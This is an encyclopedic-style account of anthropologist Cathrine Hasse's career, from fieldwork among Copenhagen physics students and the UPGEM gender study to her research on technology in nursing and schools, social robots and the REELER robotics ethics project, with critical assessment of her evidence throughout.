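# Cathrine Hasse: Career and Work as an Anthropologist of Learning, Technology and Robots

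## Training and fieldwork among physics students, to 2008

Cathrine Hasse is a Danish anthropologist and a professor at Aarhus University's Danish School of Education (DPU). She studies how people learn a culture by taking part in it. Students, nurses and engineers all have to learn things that no syllabus or manual covers, such as which questions sound sensible and whose opinion counts. People who already know these things seldom explain them, because they have stopped noticing them. Hasse has studied how newcomers learn them anyway, and what part tools and machines play, in physics departments, nursing homes, schools and robot laboratories, and most recently among students who use ChatGPT.

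Hasse took her degree in anthropology at the University of Copenhagen in 1994 and received a PhD scholarship in 1996, with the anthropologist Kirsten Hastrup as her supervisor. In *An Anthropology of Learning*, a book about fieldwork, Hasse (2015) recalls her early fieldwork in Sardinia, where she joined villagers who worked in a local tourist company, and in a Fon kingdom in Cameroon.

STS Infrastructures' profile *Cathrine Hasse* dates her PhD to 2000, while other accounts give 1999. The later date seems safer, because a 2001 article of hers cites, for details of the doctoral fieldwork, a work she wrote in 2000 that runs to more than 300 pages and is presumably the thesis. By 2001 she was working at the Danish Institute for Advanced Studies in the Humanities, and in 2002 she became associate professor at the Danish University of Education, which later joined Aarhus University as DPU.

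### What physics students learn beyond the syllabus

In participant observation, an anthropologist studies people by joining their daily life for a long period. The researcher does what the others do, keeps notes, and gradually comes to see events roughly as they see them. Hasse made this process her subject as well as her method. An anthropologist who makes mistakes on arrival is learning the same unspoken rules as any other newcomer.

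Between 1996 and 1998, Hasse did fieldwork at the Niels Bohr Institute, the University of Copenhagen's physics institute. *Institutional Creativity* (Hasse 2001) describes how she took part in daily life there as both an anthropologist and a physics student, with the consent of the students and the authorities. According to a biography from the Laboratory of Comparative Human Cognition (LCHC) in San Diego, she continued to follow the same group of young men and women, for more than six years in all.

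Hasse had read physics textbooks beforehand and expected a dreary world, but she met many students, most of them male, who fooled around with the equipment, told jokes and discussed science fiction. At first this seemed unrelated to learning physics, but she came to think it was part of the training. Most teachers, though not all, regarded play with springs, bicycle wheels and computer programs as a way to make discoveries, and the institute had a "playground" where students could try out all kinds of experiments. Although no exam tested playfulness, the playful students were praised for their creativity, while more diligent students, both men and women, felt overlooked.

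In one class that illustrates this mechanism, Hasse shared a computer with two students she calls Alexander and Anni. Their task was to produce a flat grid on the screen by typing in numbers, and the textbook explained every step. Alexander, an excellent programmer, typed while Anni made suggestions, and the grid appeared. Then, without telling the other two, Alexander began turning it into a three-dimensional ball. Anni protested that she could no longer follow, and she worried about the time. When the teacher came by, Anni started to excuse the group for having played with the exercise, but the teacher praised Alexander's initiative and encouraged him to go on. Alexander eventually returned to the textbook, but by then Anni mostly watched. After class she said she was afraid she would never learn.

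This was poor teaching, since Alexander could already program and Anni got no help. To make sense of it, Hasse uses activity theory, a school of psychology that explains an individual action by the shared purpose of the collective activity it belongs to. The standard example, from the Soviet psychologist Aleksei Leontiev, is a beater on a hunt who wants meat yet frightens the game away. His action makes sense only to someone who knows that hunters are waiting on the other side. A physics institute teaches students, but it also produces new physics. Anni behaved as a good pupil in a school, while the teacher responded as a physicist looking out for future researchers. Anni therefore received two contradictory messages, that she should solve the exercise and that it was better to play than to solve it. The anthropologist Gregory Bateson called such a trap a "double bind".

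Hasse built the concepts she has used ever since from observations like these, many of them in her book *Kultur i bevægelse* ("Culture in Motion", 2002). The interpretive frame (*tolkningsramme*) is the local academic and social frame within which people judge what is relevant and meaningful. Hasse, Bruun and Knaap (2025) add in *ChatGPT med Relationel Sokratisk Uvidenhed* that people often do not recognise the frame they are using. Cultural resources are what a person has already learned and can draw on when a new situation makes it relevant. Hasse regards them as potentials for further learning rather than a store of facts.

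Anni and Alexander brought different resources to the same computer. Alexander was in the habit of playing with programs, which the institute's frame made valuable. Anni had learned at school that correct answers earn praise, but this knowledge did not help her at the institute.

### The relational zone of proximal development

The psychologist Lev Vygotsky defined the zone of proximal development as the distance between what a learner can solve alone and what they can solve with help from an adult or a more capable peer. Two pupils who do equally well alone can therefore have different zones if one gets much further with a teacher's help.

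Hasse amends this idea by arguing that the teacher also has an actual and a potential level of development, so the zone belongs to the relation between the two people. Which of a student's possible next steps the teacher supports depends on what the teacher thinks the institution is for. If its purpose is to get everyone through the textbook, Anni has the larger zone and Alexander has more or less used his up, but a teacher who thinks the purpose is new physics sees the promising next step in Alexander's ball. Yrjö Engeström (2000), a leading activity theorist who later joined one of Hasse's projects, explained to a colleague on a mailing list that development has no fixed measure, that people have to negotiate what counts, and that the more experienced party has to develop as well.

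Hasse compares the grid-ball case with a much older one. Selma, a woman who had spent 16 years in an institution for the mentally handicapped, was thought lazy and unresponsive until the institution hired an art teacher, Henry Schaefer-Simmern. He noticed small advances in her crude drawings, praised them and trained her patiently. Her drawings grew more complex and her behaviour changed too, and in time staff took up drawing themselves. In both cases, as Hasse sees it, someone with the power to define the activity recognised a student's acts as contributions to it, and the student developed in that direction. Anni's prospects could therefore improve in several ways. She could train with other teachers until she could play too, or make her frustration heard so that teaching became the object of the class. The staff could also decide that helping those who lag behind is the institute's main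 activity, or an outsider could bring about the change, as Schaefer-Simmern did.

The argument risks circularity, because an institute's "main activity" cannot explain what its teachers praise if the observer inferred that activity from the praise. Hasse has some separate evidence, namely the playground and the many similar episodes she witnessed. But the teacher's motive is her interpretation of his conduct, and more ordinary explanations are possible. He may have just enjoyed a clever student, or favoured a male one. Hasse likens the episode to a snapshot. She also reports that other teachers at the institute would have backed Anni, which fits her claim that several activities compete there but would fit a difference in temperament equally well. The fieldwork is good evidence that unspoken standards existed and that students felt their effects, but it gives no estimate of how much those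 standards, compared with ability or prior training, decided who stayed in physics.

### From one institute to five countries

Hasse's next project, The Cultural Dimensions of Science, compared learning at universities in Denmark and Italy, because a study of one institute could not separate what belongs to physics from what belongs to Denmark. It paid special attention to the effects of material artefacts. Hasse and colleagues note that Danish physics courses give far more weight to Niels Bohr than Italian ones do. The gender balance also differed. In Italy, almost as many women as men enrolled in physics, according to *Italienske kvinder falder for fysik* (2008), an article in DPU's magazine Asterisk.

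Hasse then studied gender in physics across Europe as coordinator of UPGEM (Understanding Puzzles in the Gendered European Map), an EU-funded project that ran from 1 September 2005 to 30 September 2008 in Denmark, Estonia, Finland, Italy and Poland. In the project's main comparative book, *Break the Pattern!*, Hasse and Trentemøller (2008) report that women held 33% of associate professorships and 23% of full professorships in Italian physics. The shares were 10% and 3% in Denmark, a country with a far stronger reputation for gender equality.

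The familiar explanations each worked somewhere and failed somewhere else. Some scholars credit girls' schools, but Britain has them and few women physicists, while many eastern European countries have the women without the schools. Others point to compulsory school physics, a tradition across the former communist countries, yet Estonia had almost as few women among its associate professors as Denmark. State childcare is plentiful in Denmark and Finland and scarce in Italy, and it was in Italy that the team found the highest proportion of mothers on the staff. One new factor did emerge. Italian universities admit students to physics from a school background in classical studies. Nearly a third of an Italian physics intake came that way, according to Hasse's earlier work, and fewer than a tenth of those were men. (In UPGEM's own Italian sample the skew was milder: 9 of 14.)

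The teams gathered 239 interviews at more than 20 universities and used 208 of them for the comparison, 50 each from Italy and Poland and 36 each from the other three countries. About half the physicists were "leavers", people who had at least begun a PhD and since left academic physics in their home country. The others were still in it. Interviewers used a shared guide, worked in their own languages, and then translated the transcripts into English.

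This was a departure from the Copenhagen study. The teams did some participant observation, but *The Method of Culture Contrast* (Hasse and Trentemøller 2009) explains that long fieldwork is hard to arrange across many countries and disciplines, and culture contrast was partly a response to that. In a conventional cross-cultural study, researchers pick a category in advance and measure it in each country, so their assumptions carry into the result. With culture contrast, they put the same questions to comparable people in different places and look for connections that one group makes and another does not, counting a missing connection as a finding too. They then ask what they themselves had been taking for granted.

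"Hierarchy" was one of the words the team had wrongly assumed everyone understood. When an interviewer asked a Danish physicist about the hierarchy at her workplace, she asked what that meant. The interviewer explained that it was about who decides. She answered that she had her own money and was subject to nobody, but lacked her own equipment and was therefore subject to others. The researchers found that they disagreed about the word's meaning too.

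The word "family" mattered more for the results. Italians used it to include grandparents, aunts and uncles, while in the Nordic interviews it covered little more than the household. Hasse and Trentemøller connect this difference with careers, noting that an Italian physicist could often leave her children with relatives, while a Danish one negotiated with her husband and relied on public day care.

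For the main analysis, the Danish team removed the nationality and gender labels from the quotations, grouped quotations with similar meanings, and then restored the labels. They arrived at three ideal types of workplace culture. In a *Hercules* culture, physics is a passion that leaves no room for family, individuals fight each other openly and covertly, and a rival may use a woman's sex against her. *Caretakers* work and compete as groups, bring family life into work and put loyalty first. *Worker Bees* treat research as a job with fixed hours under a distant boss and avoid competition. Danes supplied 54 of the 73 Hercules statements in the book, though they made up about a sixth of the interviewees. Italians supplied 61 of the 89 Caretaker statements, and Estonians and Poles supplied 72 of the 86 Worker Bee statements. Finland showed no clear pattern, and UPGEM's final summary, *Understanding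 Puzzles in the Gendered European Map* (2008), states that all three cultures occurred in every country.

### How much this can say about a country

Those counts are lopsided enough to take seriously, but they cover only quotations chosen for a book, and some eloquent physicists are quoted repeatedly. Removing the labels was a sensible precaution against prejudice, but probably a weak one for the Danish material, since members of the Danish team had done those interviews themselves. The samples also covered very different shares of each country's physicists. The 36 interviews in Estonia amounted to about a third of all physicists there, while the Italian sample was a small fraction of the profession in Italy. Because the teams sought out leavers, the interviews cannot show how common leaving is, or how common any reason for it is.

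The interviewers differed by country, which matters most for the finding on sexual harassment. Danish physicists told more stories of harassment than the others did, and the team counts it among the reasons women in Denmark think of leaving. But the Polish and Estonian interviewers rarely pressed the question, which was far more awkward to ask in their countries, and Estonian interviewees responded to further questions with astonished laughter. Danish physicists may have told more stories because they experienced more harassment, were readier to call it that, or had more persistent interviewers. Hasse and Trentemøller concede that only research aimed at the subject could determine which explanation is right.

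In *Cultural work place patterns in Academia*, Hasse and Trentemøller (2011) criticise Geert Hofstede's surveys of IBM staff for building national cultures out of categories fixed in advance. They argue that workplace cultures, supported by national ones, help explain where women are missing. Denmark and Italy fit this argument, but Estonia and Poland do not. Both lean towards the Worker Bee type, yet Poland has many women in physics and Estonia has few, so the type of workplace, as UPGEM defined it, does not explain the difference. Hasse and Trentemøller write that the Worker Bee culture did not lead to a lack of women, which is hard to reconcile with the team's own figures for Estonia.

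Interviews and fieldwork can show that a way of excluding people exists and how it works from day to day, and the evidence here is rich. It is much weaker evidence for ranking or explaining whole countries, because five countries are too few to separate the effects of workplace culture from those of religion, school systems or the Soviet past. Hasse and Trentemøller wanted to add Portugal and Hungary, where relatively many physicists are women. Those would have been useful tests, because finding a mainly Herculean workplace culture in Hungary would have counted heavily against the theory.

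## Technology in care and schools, and a theory of fieldwork, 2009 to 2016

In 2009 Hasse became a professor with special responsibilities, a fixed-term Danish grade, and shifted her research from physicists to teachers, nurses and the machines their employers were buying. She still held that post in September 2011, but an LCHC biography from about 2015 or 2016 lists her as a full professor, so she was promoted between those dates. By the time of the biography, she also led the research programme Future Technologies, Culture and Learning at Aarhus University and was an honorary professor of techno-anthropology at Aalborg University.

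By 2011, when Peder Holm-Pedersen interviewed Hasse for the magazine Asterisk, the Danish government had set aside three billion kroner for new technology in public services. She complained that politicians and managers treated a device as an innovation in itself. Schools had bought interactive whiteboards, for example, although hardly anyone had studied what the boards did for teaching. A few self-taught enthusiasts built interesting lessons around them, but many teachers used them much like the old blackboard, and mainly to avoid looking old-fashioned.

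Her counter-example was a nurse who used a black rubbish sack to help change a bed. The patient could not get up and had wet the sheets, and the rules required the nurse to call porters and set up a hoist. Instead, the nurse fetched the sack from the kitchen, worked the patient onto it, turned him or her from side to side and changed the bed. Hasse called this quick, effective and rather innovative, though not quite by the book. She did not mention that hoists also protect nurses' backs, but her main point was that staff hide such solutions, so nobody can examine or improve them.

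### Technological literacy at work

The interview coincided with the start of Technucation, which Hasse coordinated with funding from the Danish Strategic Research Council. Its partners were the Danish Technological Institute and two colleges that train teachers and nurses, UCC and Metropol. Researchers visited 32 schools and hospital units between 2011 and 2014 and, according to *Technological literacy for teachers* (2017), held 149 interviews. The plan also included "living labs", in which students, practitioners and researchers would simulate work with new technology.

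The project started from the American idea of technological literacy. The International Technology Education Association (ITEA), whose school standards date from 2000, defined it as the ability to "use, manage, assess, and understand technology". In *Teknologiforståelse i et kulturperspektiv*, Hasse objects to the "we" in these standards. ITEA writes that we use technology to shape nature to our needs, which may be true of engineers, but teachers and nurses receive technology that others have designed. She also thinks ITEA treats literacy too much as an individual skill.

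One teacher's experience shows what she thinks is missing. He had to try out a program that sorted pupils into groups automatically. He had got to know it well at home and with a colleague, and had set it to make groups of seven. On the day, some pupils were ill, so he had to change the group size in front of the class, with everything visible on the big screen. The task sheet and the layout began to shift out of place. He heard the pupils becoming restless and wanted to shut everything down and tell them to take out their books.

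He knew which buttons to press but, in Hasse's view, lacked a way to deal with software that behaved differently in a real class. She suggests that he could have used the failure to teach the pupils about technology. Afterwards he could have told the designers what was wrong, asked the people who buy software for something better, or discussed with colleagues whether such repairs were worth their time. The first suggestion would have been hard for a nervous man with a restless class to follow, and he could have avoided some of the trouble by trying other group sizes at home. Her other suggestions seem stronger, because practising at home would not have repaired the program.

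The project turned this into a model for training teachers, called TECS in English and TEKU in Danish. Hasse and Lene Storgaard Brok edited a book about it in 2015. The T stands for hands-on skill with the technology. The other letters stand for the ability to analyse how a technology changes relationships between people (E, for engagement), how power shapes its complex route into the workplace (C), and how it shifts professional identities over the long term (S). Hasse cites an evaluation, published by project partner Teknologisk Institut, showing that the model gave student teachers a less instrumental view of technology. That change in view does not necessarily lead to better lessons.

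Better evidence that the colleges had left a gap comes from Teknologisk Institut's *Teknologiforståelse blandt lærer- og sygeplejerskestuderende* (2012), a survey of 1,114 student teachers and student nurses at the two colleges. About 60% in each group rated their competence with new technology as good or very good. Yet 45% of the student teachers said their course had taught them little or nothing about handling bullying and misuse on phones and social media. Almost half thought new technology was often so unstable that they had to plan lessons without it. These are students' own ratings, and the institute warns against generalising them to the whole country, but they fit Hasse's distinction between operating a technology and judging what it does.

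In *Teknologiforståelse og omsorg*, a lecture in Aarhus, Hasse (2015) gave figures on where nurses had learned to use the new technologies their job required. Most strikingly, only 8% had learned a lot from teaching at nursing school, compared with 40% from clinical placements and 43% from their free time. She concluded that nurses learn mainly at home, but a lead of three percentage points hardly supports that, and Teknologisk Institut named the clinic as the most important place for nurses to learn.

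Hasse argued that nursing courses teach care as a relationship between people and leave students to learn about technology on the ward. A nurse called Linea told the researchers that relatives of dying patients shifted their attention from the patient to the numbers on the monitor, and that colleagues on her old ward had suggested switching off the display in the room. Hasse wanted student nurses to learn how a device can change relationships in this way, how it was designed and how it reached the ward. Because devices change quickly, she wanted students to learn how to keep learning about new ones. She also wanted new theories of care that do not assume people are always in control of their instruments.

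One informant objected that the researchers seemed to want nurses to put technology ahead of professional expertise. Hasse replied that technology affects the work even when nobody pays attention to it. Linea's story supports her point, and also suggests that good nurses can notice such an effect and propose a remedy without any new theory of care.

### Social robots and multistability

Hasse explains cases like these with "multistability", a term from the American philosopher Don Ihde. It means that one device becomes different things depending on where it is used, by whom and for what. Her simplest example is a digital drip counter. With a calm patient, it stays in the background. The next day the patient is anxious and constantly checks whether the drops are coming regularly, so the nurse has to work differently with the same machine.

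Social robots gave Hasse more dramatic cases. Her field sites included a Danish nursing home with a social robot. One such robot, Paro, is a robot seal developed to calm people with Alzheimer's disease and keep them company. In her account, people also attach hopes about innovation and national progress to Paro. A resident may therefore see the seal as a pet, while managers may see it as proof of modern thinking. Clinical trials would have to test whether Paro calms people, but her argument does not depend on the result.

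The most detailed account is of two other robots, which her group studied at a municipal rehabilitation centre as part of Technucation. *Innovation i kulturøkologier* (Hasse 2017) describes MERO, a talking head on a neck, and SILBOT, a large penguin-shaped robot that the Korean institute KIST had developed as an English teacher. Danish public bodies bought SILBOT and similar robots partly to keep up with what was new. The centre wanted a robot that could give brain training to older people and others in rehabilitation. MERO's motor could not hold up its heavy head, and its neck broke. Staff then moved its exercises to SILBOT.

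SILBOT trained 32 people in groups of eight. It drove around the room and gave instructions, and the participants typed their answers on a tablet. Its remarks were often random, or it repeated the same one four or five times, and some participants told it to shut up. Yet an employee noticed that people blushed when it stopped in front of them, blinked and smiled. The speech program, translated directly from Korean, scolded people who answered wrongly, and staff spent a lot of time changing it to make it praise them instead. One employee, Vigga, came to work earlier and earlier to test the system, prepare the session and make coffee. She doubted that the project would have got the same results without this work.

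Vigga's remark matters for evaluating such robots, because a test that compares people before and after training with SILBOT also measures the effects of the coffee, the welcome and the reprogramming. Hasse notes that most studies of social robots in other countries' public sectors involve the designers or researchers interested in technical effects. In Denmark, managers of public institutions bought the robots, which let her see what happened when staff had to make them work. In *Studying Social Robots in Practiced Places* (2015), Bruun, Hanghøj and Hasse argue that researchers should look beyond the "end-user", since staff and managers also have to learn, and that anthropological fieldwork is well suited to following this learning.

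Hasse describes the centre as a cultural ecology, a changing system of people, materials and meanings in a shared setting. The anthropologist Julian Steward had used the term for the way humans adapt to their natural surroundings. In Hasse's version, people and technology have to adapt to each other, and the system either absorbs a new element or expels it. The centre dropped MERO but kept SILBOT, although it worked badly. She thinks SILBOT stayed because it marked the centre as innovative. The municipal manager who bought welfare technology complained that Korean and Japanese developers build devices because they can, and seldom look at practical needs first. This gives her view some support, but he was explaining why such robots exist. Staff may have had other reasons to keep SILBOT. They had put a lot of work into it, and some participants evidently felt a connection with it.

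The title of her 2013 article *Artefacts that talk* describes technologies as "multistable signs and tools". The distinction comes from Vygotsky, who held that tools change things in the world while signs change how people think and act. SILBOT illustrates it because the robot worked poorly as a tool but, if Hasse is right, effectively as a sign.

She brought the idea to ethics in *Multistable Roboethics* (2015), a chapter in a volume honouring Ihde. If a robot becomes different things in different places, a designer or an ethics committee cannot settle once and for all whether it is acceptable, and somebody has to reassess it wherever it is used. In *But the robot cannot refill the plate like a hostess normally does*, Bruun (2016) describes a Danish rehabilitation centre that tested a humanoid robot at mealtimes. The participants had given informed consent, but the staff also worried about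 what sort of relationship the test put people in and whether it suited the aims of the rehabilitation. A laboratory test would probably have missed these concerns. Multistability has limits, though, because some properties of a machine stay the same everywhere, and MERO's neck, for example, would presumably have broken in any country.

People also have expectations of robots before they meet one. Hasse asked pupils in Denmark and in a Tanzanian village to draw a robot doing something, and her 2020 chapter *Material concept formation* builds on the comparison. According to Aarhus University's *Digital equality*, the Danish fourth-graders started eagerly and drew square robots modelled on Star Wars, WALL-E and Lego Mindstorms. The Tanzanian pupils started slowly, most of them without any model to draw on, and produced figures that a Western viewer would not recognise as robots. In Hasse's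 terms, the Danish children had cultural resources that the task made relevant.

She connects this with a Western bias in technology. Massive open online courses are meant to offer education for everyone, but they require knowledge that their users may not have. Hasse once took an online film-making course with colleagues from Denmark and Thailand. She and her Danish PhD student enjoyed it, while a Thai colleague who spoke very good English struggled with unfamiliar concepts and references to Western films she had never heard of. Hasse thinks telling people that they are equal makes matters worse, because they then blame themselves for falling behind. The drawings cannot separate the effect of culture from that of money or access to films and toys, and the Thai colleague is a single case, but this evidence is enough to show that designers should not take such knowledge for granted.

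### Fieldwork as a way of learning

Hasse had published *Kulturanalyse i organisationer* ("Cultural Analysis in Organisations") in 2011. She gave a fuller account of how outsiders come to understand a workplace in *An Anthropology of Learning*, which Springer published in December 2014, dated 2015. The book is about how anthropologists learn about other people, rather than what they learn, which is their usual subject. Hasse builds its theory on her earlier idea that a fieldworker learns as any other newcomer does.

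The book opens with Hasse's memory of her first days as a consultant at a teachers' union. Her new boss showed her round, told her that the staff were like one big family and all equal, and gave her a staff directory that supposedly contained everything about the workplace. At lunch the next day, she sat down in the nearly empty canteen on one of the plain black chairs by the window. Her colleagues arrived, nodded and smiled, but did not join her, and she worried that she had made a fool of herself. Then one of them waved her over to a table at the other end, and a secretary explained that Hasse had sat where the head of the organisation normally ate.

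The chair looked like every other chair in the room, and no directory mentioned it. Hasse learned from her colleagues' reactions that the staff were not equal with the bosses after all, and that she should not take what she read there at face value. She calls such clashes frictions, and uses "nested frictions" for the clashes through which a newcomer to a cultural ecology learns how it works. The newcomer acts on an expectation, people or things resist, and the newcomer adjusts. Over time the frictions become fewer and the local expectations come to seem self-evident.

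She says that the story is a recollection and did not come from research. It is still a useful test of the theory, because she could tell from the friction only that something was wrong. She first feared that she had gone to lunch too early, and she learned what the mistake was only when the secretary told her. In a less friendly office, she might have had to keep guessing. Frictions also reveal only the rules that a newcomer happens to break.

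This bears on Hasse's dispute in the book with the sociologist Harry Collins over what a fieldworker can learn by talking. Collins, who studied physicists, argued that a social scientist can master the language of a field without being able to do the work. Hasse rejects the split between mind and body that she sees in this argument. She holds that fieldworkers also learn with their bodies, by being present and taking part, though she does not claim that they become physicists. They need what the educational researcher Anne Edwards calls relational expertise, the ability to recognise what matters to other people in a shared task and to work with it. The canteen example partly supports both views, because Hasse would never have asked about the chair if she had not sat on it, but she learned its meaning from a remark.

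In her fieldwork at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva, Hasse extended the question to an organisation of thousands, too many for everyone to know one another. In a 2008 article on particle physics (abstract on PhilPeople), she argues that large groups of scientists from many cultural backgrounds communicate partly through flowcharts, models and other images. Physicists have to learn to see what these images show, and they learn it through instruments, their own bodies and one another.

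The most difficult parts of the book draw on Karen Barad, a physicist and feminist theorist. Barad holds that things take on their boundaries and meanings within a relation, rather than first existing separately with fixed properties and then interacting. Barad calls this process "intra-action" and treats the researcher as part of the apparatus that produces a result. Hasse concludes from this that the meaning of an object such as the black chair arises in a particular room at lunchtime, not from the chair alone. Hasse also concludes that the anthropologist's own blunders belong in the analysis, because they are part of how the knowledge came about. Unlike some writers who draw on such theories, Hasse keeps the human learner at the centre.

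Maja Hojer Bruun, an anthropologist then at Aalborg University, reviewed the book in the Danish journal *Tidsskriftet Antropologi* in December 2016. She thought anthropologists would find much of what it says about fieldwork familiar, despite the many new concepts, and regretted that long passages on Barad and Vygotsky interrupt the flow. But she valued it for explaining fieldwork to people who have never done any. Anthropologists tend to believe that one learns fieldwork by doing it, which does not help when a philosopher or psychologist on the same project asks why it takes so long and looks so unplanned. More and more researchers in other fields were using ethnographic methods, and Bruun thought Hasse had stated clearly that personal engagement with the people one learns from sets the anthropological kind apart.

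Bruun had published the study of robots in practised places with Hasse the year before, and Hasse held her honorary professorship at Bruun's university. These ties make Bruun's praise somewhat less reliable, though they cast less doubt on her criticisms.

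## Robot makers and the people robots affect, 2017 to 2021

Engineers in Korea had programmed SILBOT to scold people, and staff later reprogrammed it to praise them instead. In her next project, REELER (Responsible Ethical Learning with Robotics), Hasse studied how far the people who create robots think about those who will use them or live with the effects. She coordinated the project from January 2017 to December 2019. The EU funded it through Horizon 2020, its research programme for 2014 to 2020. The grant was 1,998,265 euros, according to the University of Hohenheim's *Responsible Ethical Learning with Robotics*.

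The project had four partners. Hasse's group at DPU ran the project and was responsible for its final guidance. Ab.Acus, an Italian company where Maria Bulgheroni led the work, turned the results into online tools. Andreas Pyka's economists at the University of Hohenheim in Germany built computer models. The fourth partner was De Montfort University in Britain. Kathleen Richardson of De Montfort joined Hasse at the closing conference to present the project's experiments in bringing engineers and citizens together. Aarhus University's *Perspectives on Robots* (2019) announced the conference.

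### Eleven kinds of robot

The team first chose 11 kinds of robot that varied by country, sector, type of organisation and source of funding. Researchers then visited the developers and some of the workplaces, such as hospitals, where people used the machines. In *Mennesketeknologi* ("Human Technology"), an essay for a Danish anthropology journal, Hasse (2020) recalls visits to more than 20 robot laboratories in Europe, the United States and Japan. The researchers saw robots that looked like people or animals, as well as industrial, cleaning and building-site robots.

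The project's final report, *Periodic Reporting for period 2* on CORDIS, the EU's database of research results, records 160 interviews and fieldwork in 13 European countries. A presentation from December 2019 mentions 177 people, so some interviews probably included more than one person. The researchers wrote a report on each kind of robot, compared how robot makers and the people affected by robots understood them, and sorted their findings into 12 themes. The themes became a jointly written book, also called *Perspectives on Robots*.

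The UPGEM researchers had asked similar people in different countries the same questions. The REELER team instead chose varied cases and looked for what they had in common. If a problem turns up with both a hospital robot and a building-site robot, its cause probably isn't specific to either setting. But the method can't show how common the problem is among robots in general, because the team picked the cases for their variety.

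### The inner circle

According to the team, the cases all showed a gap between robot makers and affected stakeholders. REELER's *Policy Recommendations for Responsible Robotics* describes an "inner circle of robotics" with three groups. Developers are engineers, computer scientists and industrial designers. Facilitators provide money, regulation, legal advice or access to a market. Application experts know the trade the robot is for, and often buy the robot. For a milking robot, the application expert might be the owner of the dairy, who may not be the person who has to work beside it.

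Most of the people a robot affects are outside this circle. The patient is the end-user of a rehabilitation robot. A nurse or relative who has to work around the robot is directly affected without being its user. A physiotherapist who loses work because of it is distantly affected and may never see it. When robot makers don't consult these people, they tend to design for a standard body, standard mental abilities and a standard room. REELER warns that such a robot creates new problems and that people may resist or sabotage it.

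Robotic exoskeletons, for example, can help patients with spinal injuries walk, but a nurse may first have to strap the patient in. A designer could miss this work even after consulting patients. In CORDIS's *Analysing impact of robotics on daily working life*, Hasse's team gives it as an example of work for nurses that designers tended to overlook.

Jessica Sorenson, a member of Hasse's group, spent five months among engineers who were building an industrial robot cell in Denmark. In *Toward a pragmatic and social engineering ethics* (2019), she reports that the engineer who oversaw all robot development at his institute regarded ethics as a box to tick "not relevant" and thought a machine was ethical if it met the safety rules. Other engineers cared a great deal about physical safety, but one said they did not consider pride or social interaction.

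Sorenson then told the engineers about the consequences of robots elsewhere, and they began to recognise ethical issues in their own projects. But they thought these issues were someone else's responsibility, or that the design plan, their superiors or the customer left them no room to act. This makes the gap harder to close than if they had never thought about other people. Sorenson also cites research in which engineers did not change their decisions when told to follow a code of ethics, and argues that ethnographers should take part in the design process.

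There is good evidence of such a gap, but the project was not a neutral test of whether it exists. Its original objective, in CORDIS's *Responsible Ethical Learning with Robotics*, already referred to "closing the current gap" between roboticists, users and policymakers. The team could learn a lot from the fieldwork about who was missing and why, but because the project was designed to close a gap, they were unlikely to conclude that none existed. The team also did not compare robots whose makers had consulted widely with similar robots whose makers had not, as a sceptical manufacturer would want.

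### What REELER asked for

The team summarised its findings in the Human Proximity Model. "Proximity" means how well a robot fits human needs and values identified through research, rather than physical closeness. The model describes who takes part in development and who is left out, and recommends closer collaboration between them. The REELER Roadmap website provides guidance based on the model, covering matters such as shared responsibility and the effects of robots on jobs.

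REELER makes two main recommendations. The first is to develop and spread tools that show robot developers, early in a project, what they could gain from working with end-users and affected stakeholders. The second is to train "alignment experts", a new profession for people from the social sciences or humanities who also know robotics. They would study both robot makers and affected stakeholders and bring their views together. (The term is unrelated to AI alignment, the technical problem of making AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend.) The team wanted future robotics projects to include such experts, whom funders would have to pay for.

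REELER's model already has a place for "spokespersons", such as managers or municipalities, who speak for a robot's recipients from their own experience. An alignment expert would be another go-between, but one who is supposed to have done fieldwork on both sides and to be able to speak also for people nobody else would think of, like the physiotherapist. That is an advantage, but Sorenson's engineers suggest that it won't be enough unless the expert also has some power over the design plan. If the developer pays the expert and can ignore their advice, the expert might mostly help the developer look responsible.

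The team also tested two ways for robot makers and the people robots affect to meet without an expert in between. In a mini-public, citizens such as nurses, factory workers and construction workers discuss a robot directly with developers and decision-makers. In sociodrama, roboticists act out a situation as someone else, such as an old person in a care home. Hasse says that this makes them think of issues they would otherwise have missed. CORDIS describes both methods positively but concedes that the drama methods have limitations and are not easily accessible. A roboticist playing a care-home resident also relies on their own idea of old age, so the exercise can reveal their assumptions without correcting them.

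Pyka's group contributed agent-based models, which are computer simulations of many individuals or firms that follow set rules and interact. One model estimated how the spread of robots would affect employment, wages, inequality and the need for retraining, and what difference a robot tax, a universal basic income or "flexicurity" (easy hiring and firing combined with income support and retraining) would make. Another was to simulate collaboration by varying who met whom, how often, and at what stage of the design. According to CORDIS, its results were to be validated with the project's partners. The partners could catch errors, but only data from real design projects could show whether engineers learn from meetings the way the simulated ones do. The team also used its interviews to make BuildBot, a board game that takes players through the design of a robot.

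There is little evidence that anyone outside the project has adopted these ideas. CORDIS states that a major German technology firm has taken up social drama, but does not name the firm or describe the results. No funder appears to require alignment experts, and there seems to be no published example of a robot that turned out differently because its makers used the model or the roadmap.

The project reached potential users. Hasse, Stine Trentemøller and Sorenson edited De Gruyter's *Special Issue on Ethnography*, which grew out of a workshop at a human-robot interaction conference in Chicago in March 2018. In December 2019, Juan Jose Fernandez of the European nurses' federation EFN spoke alongside the team and called for nurses to be involved in design from the start. He was more hopeful about robots than Hasse usually is. By his figures, 65.9% of nursing tasks were indirect nursing, the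 kind he thought robots could mostly help with, and he suggested that robots might attract young people to the profession.

### Could a robot learn as people do?

During REELER, Hasse also wrote the more theoretical *Posthuman learning* (2019). It starts from a 1980 report in which the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus and his brother Stuart, an engineer, argued that computers would never learn like humans. People begin with rules, but as they become experts their learning becomes uncertain, intuitive and sensitive to context. A learner driver may change gear at a set speed, for example, while an experienced driver responds to the sound of the engine and the slope of the road without consulting a rule.

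Hasse agrees but thinks the brothers say too little about other people. She adds that learning builds on earlier learning, and is collective and involves material things from the start. Even the learner driver's first rules come from an instructor, in a car that others designed, on roads where people have agreed how to behave. She concludes that human-like AI is not possible until robots are social and ground their knowledge in a shared material culture.

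Whether the conclusion holds depends largely on what "human-like" means. If it refers to how a system learns, the conclusion is close to true by definition. Hasse defines human learning as something that happens within a culture, so a machine outside any culture doesn't learn like a human, whatever it can do. If it refers to what a system can do, the conclusion is a prediction, and it has held up badly. In late 2026, AI agents often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, and AI systems have solved some of the most famous open problems in mathematics. But their abilities are uneven, and they still fail at many shorter jobs that an experienced employee could do.

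The Dreyfus brothers argued against programs that followed explicit rules. Today's systems learn patterns from huge numbers of examples and respond to context quite well, so that part of the argument no longer separates these systems from people. Hasse's addition holds up somewhat better. Language models learn largely from human writing, a product of collective learning, so they depend on culture too. But they learn it second-hand, without having grown up among other people, and this has been enough for a great deal of expert work.

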